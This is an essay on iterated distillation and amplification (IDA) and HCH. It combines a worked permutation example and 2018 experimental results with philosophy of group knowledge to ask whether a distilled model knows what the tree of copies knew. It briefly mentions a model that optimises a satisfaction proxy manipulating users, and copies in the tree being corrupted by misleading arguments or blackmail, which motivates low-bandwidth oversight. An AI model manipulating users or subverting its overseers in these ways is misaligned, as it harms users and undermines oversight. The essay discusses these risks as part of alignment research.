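# Whether a model trained on a group's answers comes to know what the group knew

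## The tree of human copies and the model trained to match it

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed way to train an AI model on questions that no single person could answer, or even grade. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the partial answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer directly. For example, suppose a person has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. One assistant estimates what each design would cost and another estimates how many people it would serve, each with assistants of its own. The person weighs their reports and picks the second design. After enough training on questions like this, a single model can read the two designs and pick the second one directly. The model gives the same answer as the person and assistants together, but it is much less obvious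 whether it knows that the second design is better, or knows any of what the assistants found out.

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) as a contribution to AI safety. It addresses tasks that lack a practical training signal, meaning a measure of how well a model is doing during training. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can score an economic policy in the time that training allows. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers tend to use a measurable stand-in for these tasks, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a model that optimizes the stand-in hard enough may end up manipulating the users. IDA would replace the stand-in with the judgement of a person who has a lot of help.

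### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Amplification combines a person, H, with several copies of the current assistant, X, to form a composite system called Amplify(H, X). H receives a question, asks the copies subquestions, and uses their replies to write an answer. Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares H to a chief executive, who gets far more done with a large team than alone. The system need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues require only that it do somewhat better than one copy of X, since any improvement gives X something to learn from.

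A team is slow and expensive to run, so developers train one model to give the team's answers directly, a step called distillation. That model becomes the assistant in the next round. H is the same person in every round but now has better help, so the team's answers improve, and developers train a new model to match them.

Cotra compares IDA to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without human games. Its neural network suggests moves, and a slow search through possible continuations starts from those suggestions and finds better moves. Training then moves the network towards the search's choices, and the cycle repeats with the improved network until searching no longer changes its probabilities. The comparison is limited because the rules of Go define winning, which gives the search a goal, while in IDA the only standard of a good answer lies in how H chooses to combine the subanswers.

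If every distillation were perfect, the first useful assistant would answer as H does alone. The second would answer as H does with helpers who each answer as H does alone, and the tenth as H would at the top of a ten-level hierarchy of copies of H. Christiano calls the idealised limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. The copies that together answer one question form the tree. The root is the copy that gives the final answer, and the record is the subquestions and subanswers that led to it.

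HCH is a fixed point of amplification, meaning that amplification leaves it unchanged: HCH = Amplify(H, HCH). More than one system can satisfy this equation. If H passes every question to the assistant unchanged, any assistant satisfies it, and no copy does any work. The copies therefore have to ask easier questions than the ones they receive, until they reach questions a person can answer unaided.

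Nobody can run HCH, which calls for an unlimited supply of copies of one person. IDA can at best approximate it, and each distillation may add errors that later rounds build on. Cotra lists conditions the scheme would have to meet to yield a model that is both very capable and faithful to its user. Distillation and amplification must both preserve H's values and add no new aims. At least some people must also be able to reach any level of ability by delegating, given enough time and memory. She thinks these conditions are probably necessary but probably not sufficient.

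### The algorithm of 2018

Christiano and colleagues built a small working version. Each question in it concerns a *context*, a body of facts too large for H to take in as a whole, though H can look up single facts. Four processes run side by side:

1. The program draws a question Q from the training distribution, the range of questions (with their frequencies) on which the model trains. H puts a subquestion to X, reads the answer, puts another, and after a fixed number k of these writes a final answer A. The program stores the transcript: Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
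2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions, that is, which subquestion H asks next and which final answer H gives.
3. The program draws further questions, and H′ takes H's place at the head of the team. This time the program keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X learns from these pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce A when it receives Q.

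H′ stands in for the human, H, to reduce H's workload. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which is easier than answering the questions outright, so a modest number of examples from H should be enough.

The record therefore reaches only H′, while X trains only on pairs of questions and answers. The program splits each question once, rather than building a full tree, and has the current X answer the parts. The lower levels of the tree therefore contribute only through what X has already learned. At first X answers at random and its help is worthless, but H can answer some questions alone, and X learns those first. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn, so H and X together stay slightly ahead of X alone.

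### A permutation worked by hand

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments is simple enough to follow on paper. The context is a permutation σ, a rule that sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, never two numbers to the same place. The question is where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). H can look up a single application, σ(x), and always gets the right value. For anything longer, H uses two identities:

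σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Each subquestion has an exponent at most half as large as the question it came from, so the splitting always comes to an end. Here is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Let the question be σ⁵(1). Since 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, the second identity gives σ⁵(1) = σ(σ²(σ²(1))). The root needs σ²(1) first, then σ² of whatever number comes back, then one lookup of its own. Written out in full, with a copy of H in every position, the tree looks like this:

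| Copy | Question it receives | Values it sees | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First helper | σ²(1)? | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 6 | 6 |
| Second helper | σ²(6)? | σ(6) = 2, σ(2) = 7 | 7 |
| Root | σ⁵(1)? | σ²(1) = 6, σ²(6) = 7, σ(7) = 3 | 3 |

Neither helper can tell that its question is part of computing a fifth power. The first would get the same question from someone who only wanted σ²(1). The full sequence is 1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 7 → 3, but the root sees only 1, 6, 7 and 3 and never learns that 4 and 2 came in between. Every step is known to some copy in the tree, but no copy knows them all, so one can ask whether the tree as a group knows something that none of its members does. The root's share of the lookups shrinks fast as the exponent grows. In a full tree for σ⁶³(x), which has 31 copies, the root makes one of the 63 lookups.

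X receives only the context, the question "σ⁵(1)?" and the answer 3. It does not receive the intermediate values 6 and 7, which the root had. X may well be trained separately on "σ²(1)?" with the answer 6, because the training distribution has to include subquestions for X to be useful as a helper. But nothing in the data marks that example as a step towards finding σ⁵(1).

X also reads the whole table before it answers, which H never gets to do. X can therefore use methods that the copies in the tree cannot. In the permutation above, 1, 4, 6, 2, 7 and 3 form a loop of six, and 5 and 8 form a loop of two. Six applications return every number to where it started, so five applications are equivalent to one step backward. To find σ⁵(1), X only needs to find the number that σ sends to 1, which is 3. A model that had learned this shortcut would match the tree's answer by using σ(3) = 1, a fact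 that no copy in the tree looked up.

The trick is only an illustration, but Christiano and colleagues expect differences of this kind. They write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. X might solve the task in a completely different way, treating the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem one by one can be much less efficient. They base this expectation on how the training works. Their results don't confirm it, because they measured how often X gave the right answer, not how it got there.

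### The results and what came after

These early experiments used small transformers (the neural networks behind today's language models) on five toy tasks. Besides the permutations, X had to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of other variables, sum a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of a point's connected group. Problem size rose from 8 to 64 as X improved.

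A hard-coded algorithm, not a person, played H and split each question by a fixed rule. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary by OpenAI, where the work was done, attributes this choice to the complications that real people would have added to a first test. All five tasks have direct solutions, which the experimenters pretended not to know. These solutions made it easy to check X against the truth, which would be impossible for the tasks that IDA is meant for.

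X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model that trained on correct answers. The saving was in what the expert had to supply:

| Task | Calls to the algorithm that played H |
|---|---|
| Chain of variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation | 7,000 |
| Pattern sums | 10,000 |
| Connected groups | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas with IDA an outside expert would have had to answer only the calls counted in the table, at most 24,000 for any one task. This comparison slightly overstates IDA's advantage if it is read as a saving in training. X still had to train on a very large number of question-and-answer pairs, and generating them with H′ and X roughly doubled the computation per question.

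X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. Christiano and colleagues broke down accuracy on the permutation task by the number of splits a question needs, and X trailed the amplified system at each depth. The amplified system was in turn slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level shallower, because it needs several correct subanswers to get one answer right.

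The experiments show that, for tasks with a clean rule for splitting every question, a model can acquire from answers alone an ability that no one demonstrated to it from start to finish. They don't show whether people can split messy real questions, as Christiano and colleagues point out. They also tested X only on new questions of the same kinds and within the same range of sizes as in training, so they give little idea of how well it would have done on other kinds of questions or sizes outside that range.

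*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distilled a debate instead of the tree used by Christiano and colleagues. In most of the tests, five copies of one language model answered a question, read each other's reasoning and revised their own over several rounds. A single, usually smaller model then trained on the results. This raised its performance by an average of 4.8% across the experiments and left it only slightly behind the full debate. In an earlier pilot study, Luo and colleagues had trained the student on the final answers alone, but it tended to overfit to the particular task and generalised poorly, so they went on to train on the reasoning as well. This was a pilot, with a different sort of group and with answer keys to filter out mistakes, so it does not refute the 2018 design. But it suggests that discarding the record of the reasoning can weaken a model in ways that its accuracy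 on familiar questions would not reveal.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes says he thinks none of the original programme's algorithms would work very well, and that the resulting systems would be too weak to matter much either to the danger from superintelligent AI or to its solution. His doubt is about how much such a model could do, which is a separate question from what a model knows when it has learned to match a group. The question of what it knows applies to a distilled debate as much as to a distilled tree.

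### What it takes to know something

Whether X knows that σ⁵(1) = 3 depends on what knowing requires. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) lays out the traditional account, on which a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Belief here means being more or less sure of something, not just thinking it likely. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

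Most philosophers now think that these three conditions are not enough, because a belief that meets them can still be true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a case in the eighth century. Travellers on a hot day see what they take to be water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot there happens to be water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had good grounds for it, but they did not know. Edmund Gettier made cases of this type famous in 1963. Philosophers since then have usually added a condition to rule out such luck, although no version of it has won general acceptance. The word "know" may also have a looser sense in which true belief is enough. A teacher who asks how many pupils know the capital of Austria may only want to count those who say "Vienna".

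Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and two of their answers bear directly on distillation. According to evidentialism, as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defend it, a belief is justified if it is the attitude that best fits the evidence one has. According to reliabilism, as Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, so that most of the beliefs it produces are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) treats Goldman's proposal as the turning point. The root's evidence for the answer 3 included the subanswers 6 and 7, which never reach X, but X might well have a process that gives true answers nearly every time.

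Knowing that something is so also differs from understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example that one can know it is raining just by opening one's eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces, while understanding involves grasping how things are connected. A person who hears from a trustworthy colleague that σ⁵(1) = 3 may well know it, but someone who has seen that 1 lies on a loop of six understands why it is 3 and can work out unaided that σ⁵(4) = 1.

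## What the tree knows that no copy in it knows

The traditional conditions for knowledge apply to one person at a time. A tree has many members, and it may know things that none of them knows individually. If it does not, anything a distilled model could acquire from the tree was already known by at least one copy. If it does, the model has more to acquire, and it is less obvious what acquiring it would involve.

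### Accounts of group knowledge

On the summative view, a group knows something only if at least one of its members does. Anthony Quinton held a stricter version in 1975, on which saying that a group believes something is an indirect way of saying that all or most of its members believe it. But a government can know something because a few of its ministers do. Kallestrup (2022) therefore amends the view in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* before arguing against it. On the amended view, a group knows something when a significant number of its operative members, those with the authority to decide for the group, know it. In the tree, only the root has that authority. The tree therefore knows that σ⁵(1) = 3, on this view, if and only if the root does, and it does not know that σ(1) = 4, although the first helper looked it up.

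The summative view has trouble with divergence cases, in which a group seems to know something that none of its members knows. Joshua Habgood-Coote discusses several in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*. In one, NASA divides the work of building a space shuttle among specialists. A programmer writes the software, a chemist makes the fuel, and an engineer builds the fuselage. None of them knows anything about the others' tasks, yet they build the shuttle successfully. It seems true both that NASA knows how to build a shuttle and that nobody at NASA does. In another, a group of scouts wants to find out whether a cycle path is free of litter. Each scout searches one stretch and finds nothing. Before they report their results, each knows only that one stretch is clean, but together they seem to know that the whole path is.

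Ordinary speakers agree, at least about the shuttle. Jenkins and colleagues (2014) gave 116 people a case like it and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with various claims about who knew what. They did not report results for this case separately, so Habgood-Coote ran their tests again on it alone:

| Claim | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The group knows | 6.48 |
| Some member knows | 3.10 |
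| Each member knows | 1.68 |

Answers to the middle claim varied the most, so people were surer that the group knew than that no single member did. The case also concerns knowing how to do something rather than knowing a fact. And people may speak loosely about groups, so Habgood-Coote puts more weight on how we use claims about what a group knows, which is to predict what the group will do and to decide whom to ask. Suppose each member of a rowing club spends a party in a different room and remembers everyone who came in, but no guest list exists and no member met all the guests. A police officer who wanted the names would do well to ask the club.

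Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship, the USS Palau, provides a real example. According to Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, no member of the crew knows the ship's location, but the crew as a whole does and steers accordingly. Questioning the sailors one by one would not reveal the location, because the crew does not use its information that way.

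Alexander Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows*, draws on research into distributed cognition of this kind, and on Durkheim's sociology, to argue that scientific knowledge can belong to a social entity. He had set out his account in 2010, in a paper that also introduced the shuttle case. It is a functional account, on which a group knows something if the information plays the same sort of part in the group's life as knowledge plays in a person's. Hiller and Randall quote his three requirements, which come to this:

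1. The group characteristically produces outputs that are propositions, things that can be true or false.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make these outputs true, or more likely to be true.
3. The outputs feed into the group's actions or its further thinking.

Science meets all three, with its publications, its peer review, and the policies and experiments that build on published results. On Bird's account, a group can know something that none of its members is aware of. If Dr N. publishes a finding in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone else forgets it, the scientific community still knows it because people can still find the article. But the community does not know what the reclusive Dr Q. discovered and kept to herself.

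The tree easily meets the first and third requirements. Every copy produces an answer, every answer below the root feeds into the work of the copy above, and the root's answer goes to whoever asked. The second requirement is harder to meet. In the permutation task, the lookups are always right and the two identities always hold. But on a question about a transit system, a false subanswer may be caught only if the copy that receives it judges it to be false, and that copy may have no way to check. On Bird's account, then, a tree counts as a knower only if its checks are good enough.

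Habgood-Coote thinks that Bird asks for too much in the way of collective processing. NASA could have hired self-taught specialists who already had all the skills it needed, and it would still have known how to build a shuttle. On his own Fragmented Knowledge account, a group knows an answer to a question when it meets four conditions:

1. Some members know partial answers to the question, or answers to its subquestions.
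2. Combining these yields the answer.
3. The answer is available for the group to act on, which means that the group is disposed to act on it in the relevant tasks, when circumstances are normal and the group is working as its rules prescribe.
4. It is available because of what the members know.

The third condition rules out a string quartet in which the first violinist has learnt both violin parts and the second violinist has learnt nothing. Between them the players know every note, but they do not know how to perform the piece. Habgood-Coote presents the conditions as sufficient for group knowledge and does not commit to their being necessary, although he also uses them to say when a group is ignorant.

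This account suits the tree well, since both work by dividing questions. The helpers' questions are subquestions only in a loose sense. On its own, σ²(6) = 7 does not rule out any value for σ⁵(1). It helps only when combined with σ²(1) = 6, which members of the tree also have. Habgood-Coote allows for such questions, which he calls casual subquestions. Their answers bear on the main question only when combined with other accessible information. Together with the root's own lookup, σ(7) = 3, these two facts give σ⁵(1) = 3, and the tree can act on the result by stating it.

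### Lackey's objections

Jennifer Lackey denies that a group can know something that none of its members is aware of. One of her arguments starts from the premises that it is rational to act on what you know and that a group can act only through its members. No living scientist is aware of Dr N.'s finding. If scientists asserted it anyway, or approved a drug whose use depended on it, they would be right only by luck. Since it would be irrational for the scientific community to act as if the finding were true, Lackey concludes that the community does not know it.

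Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, replies that these scientists would be acting in accordance with the finding, but not acting on it. Likewise, an individual may know a fact and yet assert it for reasons unrelated to her knowing it. Her assertion is then irrational, but she still knows the fact. For the community to act on Dr N.'s finding, the article has to help cause the decision. Povich imagines an automated system that searches old results for sound statistics, and a second system that uses its results to recommend a drug. A scientist then clicks "approve". Nobody is aware of the finding, but it has led to the approval through a reliable process. Habgood-Coote similarly argues that a member's action on behalf of the group is proper when it expresses what the group knows.

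Lackey also discusses automation, using an example she adapts from Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of a UN population commission enter data into a computer, which calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the US is rising and sends this result to a newspaper. No one on the commission ever sees it. Lackey points out that if the commission voted on more funding for programmes for Latinos, its members would vote no, because they would have no evidence of a need. Hiller and Randall accept this but think it shows only that a vote of uninformed members is a bad way for this particular group to use its knowledge. The members could have agreed in advance that the commission's vote would follow automatically from the calculated birth rate. The result would then have determined the vote, still without anyone being aware of it.

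Both replies describe a mechanism that carries the unread information to the point where the group acts. They make a good case that a group with such a mechanism can know what no member knows, but they don't show that a group knows information it merely possesses. Lackey's other argument addresses that kind of information. She compares Dr N.'s article to an unopened letter on her desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. Until she reads the letter, she is in a position to know about the crime but does not know about it. She sees no reason to judge the scientific community differently.

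Povich objects that the comparison assumes what it is supposed to show. Nobody thinks Lackey already knows the contents of the letter, but the dispute is about whether the community knows the contents of the article. He would compare the article to a memory that a person has but isn't recalling.

Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, replies with a case in which the founder of a lemonade company protects a recipe with a password. She tells one employee the first character. She tells each of the others only that if the previous character is such-and-such, the next one is such-and-such. No employee has any belief about what the last character is, although their information jointly entails it. Koscholke finds it natural to say that the employees as a group know the password. He also argues against Lackey's principle that one does not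 know what one has not accessed. He argues that a person who knows that today is Thursday also knows that today is Thursday or some other thing is true, even if he has never thought of that other thing.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the person needs only one obvious step from a single fact he has in mind, whereas working out the password requires a long chain of facts that nobody has put together. Koscholke does not consider any of his arguments conclusive. He also argues that a room containing the employees would reply to written requests in roughly the same way as a room containing one person who knew the password. But if giving the same replies were enough for knowledge, X would know whatever the tree knows as soon as it matched the tree's answers, so anyone who uses this argument has already assumed an answer to the question about X.

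Some of Lackey's critics accept her judgment about a case of a missing child. One Chicago police officer knows that a seven-year-old boy is missing. Another knows that the boy was wearing a Frida Kahlo T-shirt that morning, and a third has seen a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in a park. No officer knows what the other two know. Hiller and Randall agree with Lackey that the police do not know that the child in the park is probably the missing boy. But they think the police would know this if the officers had sent their reports to a system that matched them and printed an alert, even before anyone read it. If the system had broken down unnoticed, the police would not have known, although the officers' minds would have been the same. So what a group knows may depend on its equipment as well as on its members' minds. Kallestrup disagrees with this conclusion. He accepts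 that groups can know more than their members but holds that what they know is always anchored in the states, processes and relations of individuals.

### The answer and its grounds

The tree avoids the failure in the missing-child case because every subanswer goes to a copy that asked for it. It is more like the case of the scouts after they have reported to a leader, who then knows, on their word, that the whole path is clean. At that point the case is no longer a counterexample to the summative view. Likewise, the root receives 6 and 7, looks up σ(7), and answers 3. If a copy can learn from other copies' testimony, at least one copy in the tree knows the answer by the time the tree gives it.

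There are exceptions. *Epistemology of HCH* applies Joe Collman's argument about AI debate to HCH: a human who mainly wants to do good may respond with something more important than an answer to the question he received, such as a cure for a cancer. The root's output would then express no belief about the original question. A root may also distrust a helper who is right and overrule it. In a similar case from Habgood-Coote, every member of the rowing club wrongly believes that exactly four people came to the party, so they block a correct report that three came. The members' partial lists were correct, but the club no longer knows who came, because it will not act on them.

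Usually, though, the root believes the answer, but the full grounds for it are spread across the tree. In the permutation example, no copy knows the whole route from 1 to 3. In the example of two transit designs, the person at the top knows each design's total cost and how many people it would serve, while the assistants, or their own assistants, know the details behind these figures.

Jeroen de Ridder thinks much scientific knowledge is like this, with the reasons for trusting a result divided among the specialists in a team. John Hardwig and Boaz Miller have also written about reasons that no one person holds. Habgood-Coote distinguishes this from the shuttle and litter cases, in which the members divide up the thing known and not just the reasons for it. But he notes that his account can also cover it by treating the reasons as the answer to a further question.

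One such question for the tree is which route 1 takes to 3. Its members know all the pieces of the answer, and the pieces fit together, so the tree meets the first two of Habgood-Coote's conditions. Availability is harder to meet. The helpers pass up only the numbers 6 and 7, so the tree can state where 1 ends up but not how it gets there. The root could find the route by asking new questions, but the tree would then be conducting a second inquiry rather than using what the first helpers knew.

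If the people who run the tree keep the record and consult it when they check an answer, the tree can report the route and act on it. Storing the record without ever looking at it would probably not be enough. Hiller and Randall count scientific journals, which scientists maintain in order to find things in them later, as part of what the scientific community knows. They do not count a clue in an old police file that nobody routinely searches as part of what the police know.

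They also describe a Pi Society, whose 1,000 members have each memorised a different run of 1,000 digits of π. A sheet of paper lists the members' names in the right order. Together they know the first million digits, but if the sheet were destroyed they would cease to know them, even though no one had forgotten a digit. Likewise, the record allows the tree to know the whole route when no copy does, and X trains without the record.

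### Trees that work in fragments

In some versions of the tree, the copies may not understand even the answer. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer, his term for the human whom the tree copies. A high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day for each input and can read as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set. Christiano has speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders calculates that inputs in this range hold 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a simple greyscale image.

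The limit is there for security. A misleading philosophical argument or a threat of blackmail might corrupt one copy, which could then spread the attack to others. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the designers could verify that none of them has this effect. Saunders concludes that Christiano intends his approach to use low-bandwidth oversight, the version with this limit.

A low-bandwidth copy can pass information along without looking at it. The root could therefore deliver a page of text that no copy has read, assembled by copies that each handled a few words. The scouts would be in the same position if they never reported to anyone. In other tasks, the root could read the answer but not much else. Christiano has suggested how such a tree could classify a picture of a cat. The claim that it is a cat rests on a claim about pointed ears, which rests on a claim about two lines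 that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to single pixels. The root could read the word "cat", but no copy would have seen enough of the picture to recognize one.

Saunders adds that such a tree would not reason as a human does. People draw on implicit knowledge when they see a whole task, and much of that knowledge may be lost when the task is split into small pieces.

The accounts of group knowledge differ on whether the tree knows what the unread page says. On the summative view, it does not. On Bird's account it can, if its way of handling the pieces is reliable enough. Habgood-Coote's conditions also allow it, but only if the copies know the pieces, and they might not. Saunders points out that once the set of inputs is finite, one could replace the human with a lookup table of what he does with each one. A lookup table can return the right fragment every time without knowing anything,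 so the tree would have no partial knowledge to combine. Bird sets no requirements on what the members know, so a tree of tables might still satisfy his account. But his account is about communities of people, and it is doubtful whether it should extend to a system with no people in it.

### One person in every position

Even when people fill every position in the tree, they are all copies of one person, which gives some reason to doubt that the tree is a group. In his early work on the idea, Christiano tried to define what a single person would conclude under ideal conditions. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines spending a few days on a question with all his normal tools and an oracle that can tell him his considered judgment about any other question. His considered judgment about the original question is whatever he would then answer. *Epistemology of HCH* likewise interprets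 HCH as a philosophical abstraction of a person's enlightened judgement. On this reading, the tree is one thinker with a great deal of time, and is no more a group than a person who works out σ⁵(1) alone over several sittings.

However, the copies do not share what they learn. A single thinker who went through all five steps would have had the numbers 4 and 2 in mind at some point and might still remember them at the end, but the root never had them. The tree is more like someone who solves each part of a problem on a different day, writes down only the result, and forgets the rest. He would finish with the answer but without most of its grounds, as the root does, though he would be relying on his own notes instead of on testimony. Reading the tree as one thinker therefore does not give the root the grounds it lacks.

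What a group knows also depends less on who its members are than one might expect. Hiller and Randall imagine a basketball team and a chess club with exactly the same members. In their view, the team knows what a 2-3 zone defence is and the club does not, because only the team's activities involve learning and using facts of that kind. Kallestrup describes a group as a structure of related positions that individuals fill, with a joint intention to carry out a shared task. Copies of H who understand that they are answering parts of one another's questions could satisfy this description.

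The copies' similarity may still reduce what the tree knows by making its checks less effective. A reviewer can notice a mistake that an author keeps missing, partly because the reviewer thinks differently. A second copy of H might catch a careless slip by the first, but it would be prone to the same misconceptions. Bird's account requires mechanisms that filter out falsehoods, so these less effective checks make it harder for the tree to count as a knower.

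### A team that never meets

A more serious doubt is that no one ever assembles the full tree. Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021) about a related proposal, AI safety via debate, calls the tree in IDA "implicit". Christiano and colleagues carry out only one step of decomposition in each iteration, and they put "approximates" in quotation marks when they say the finished model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The copies in that team never work on a question together, so X cannot learn from them what they would know only if someone ran the tree.

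Each round does involve a small real group, made up of H and several copies of the current X. Suppose that in a late round H wants to find σ⁵(1), asks X for σ²(1) and σ²(6), and gets the answers 6 and 7. No copy of H has looked up σ(1). X has read the table and arrived at 6 by whatever method it has learned. On Habgood-Coote's account, this group would know the answer if its members knew the parts, but the parts come from X. Whether the group knows that σ⁵(1) = 3 may therefore depend on whether X knows that σ²(1) = 6 or only gives the right answer. The question about the final model already arises for the assistants that helped to train it, except on the simplest questions, which H can answer without help.

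An algorithm played H in the 2018 experiments, so the small groups contained no people and are not examples of a human team whose knowledge a model might have acquired.

Real trees are possible on a small scale. The research organisation Ought has had people evaluate claims about film reviews while seeing only one step of the argument, and *Epistemology of HCH* describes Ought's experiments as attempts to build a bounded HCH in the real world. The debates that Luo and colleagues distilled also took place in full. A model trained on the output of a group like these may be able to learn something the group actually knew. In IDA as Christiano and colleagues carried it out, by contrast, X could at best come to know what a large team would have known, and only by learning from a series of small groups that each relied on an earlier version of X.

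## Reproducing answers and being able to find them

A pupil who has memorised last year's answer sheet can give the right answers without being able to do the sums. X might be in the same position, since it trains only on questions and answers. Whether X can find answers for itself depends only on how it handles questions, so this is easier to settle than whether it believes or knows anything.

### Three kinds of question

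A model *merely reproduces* an answer if it gives it only because its training data paired that answer with that question. To apply this definition, we can imagine training the model again without the pair or any rewording of it, with everything else unchanged. If the new model could get the answer only by luck, the original was merely reproducing it, but if the new model would get the answer anyway, the original did not need to have seen it.

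X can therefore repeat a stored answer only if it trained on the question. Suppose it trained on σ⁵(1) for the permutation of eight numbers in the worked example, where the answer was 3. If someone asks this question again, X may have stored the 3. If someone asks for σ⁵(1) in a permutation that X has never seen, X has no answer from the tree to repeat, although the tree would give one if somebody ran it. The new question still comes from the same distribution as the training questions.

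Questions of a new kind lie outside that distribution. Examples are the value of σ¹⁰⁰(1), since every exponent in training was below 64, and which number σ⁵ sends to 3. The tree could work out σ¹⁰⁰(1) with the same two identities and more copies of H, but X's training does not guarantee that X could do so, and the 2018 experiments did not test whether it could.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews methods for passing skills from one AI agent to another, makes a similar distinction with an example from software maintenance. A coding agent has to make a program work with a new version of a library. It changes the code everywhere at once, breaks something else, undoes the change, and then makes a smaller fix that passes all the tests. A student could not reuse a stored copy of this fix on another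 program with different files and a different fault, but it could reuse the agent's strategy of reproducing the fault, keeping changes small, testing widely, and undoing whatever makes things worse.

### Block's lookup table

A model may give the right answer to every question in some range without being able to find those answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, supports this by describing a machine built to pass a test. The machine has to hold a typed conversation for an hour without the judge being able to tell it from a person. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list all of the conversations in which one side's remarks make sense.

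When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The programmers might base all the machine's remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha.

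Block grants that the machine has a capacity to reply sensibly, unlike a two-way radio, which needs a person at the other end to hear each question and think of a reply. But he denies that the intelligence on display belongs to the machine. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant.

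One objection is that any intelligent machine would then show only the intelligence of its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would show its own intelligence, even though people built it, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents did much to produce it.

Suppose a tree had answered every question in the permutation task and X had stored all the answers. X would be right every time, but the tree would have found each answer. X could *give* the answers in the sense that a printed table of logarithms can, but it could not *find* them. So even a perfect match between X's answers and the tree's does not by itself show that X can find answers. Koscholke's comparison between a room of employees and a room with one person who knows the password has the same problem, because a lookup table in a third room could send out the same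 replies.

Block's machine has an entry for every possible conversation, so a judge could not expose it by trying unusual remarks. But such a machine is possible only in principle. A real model trains on a limited number of examples. If there are far more possible questions than examples, the model's success on new questions is strong evidence that it does more than look answers up.

### Too many permutations for a table

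In the permutation task, this evidence is about as strong as it could be. A set of 64 numbers has 64! permutations, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹, and each permutation allows questions about 64 starting numbers and 62 exponents, from 2 to 63. Christiano and colleagues drew the permutations at random, and X needed only modestly more training than ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples.

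If X had trained on 100 million examples, each with a different permutation of 64 numbers, it would have trained on about one in 10⁸¹ of the possible permutations. The actual number was lower, because the program generated several questions about each permutation and many permutations had fewer than 64 numbers. A table of the training examples would almost certainly not contain a fresh permutation of 64 numbers used in a test.

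A less rigid table might use the answer for the most similar stored permutation, but this would not help much either. Two random permutations agree, on average, in one place. Even the closest of tens of millions would typically agree with a new one in only about 10 of its 64 places, and a single wrong step on the way from x to σᵏ(x) usually makes the answer wrong. X did far better than a pure guess, which would be right once in 64 times. The experimenters made the permutations larger only when X matched at least 85% of the answers in its current data, and X reached size 64. It also did well on a separate test set, a third of which was problems of size 64.

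The argument depends on the size of the problem, as a count of the possible questions shows:

| Numbers in the set | Permutations | Questions with their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁹² |

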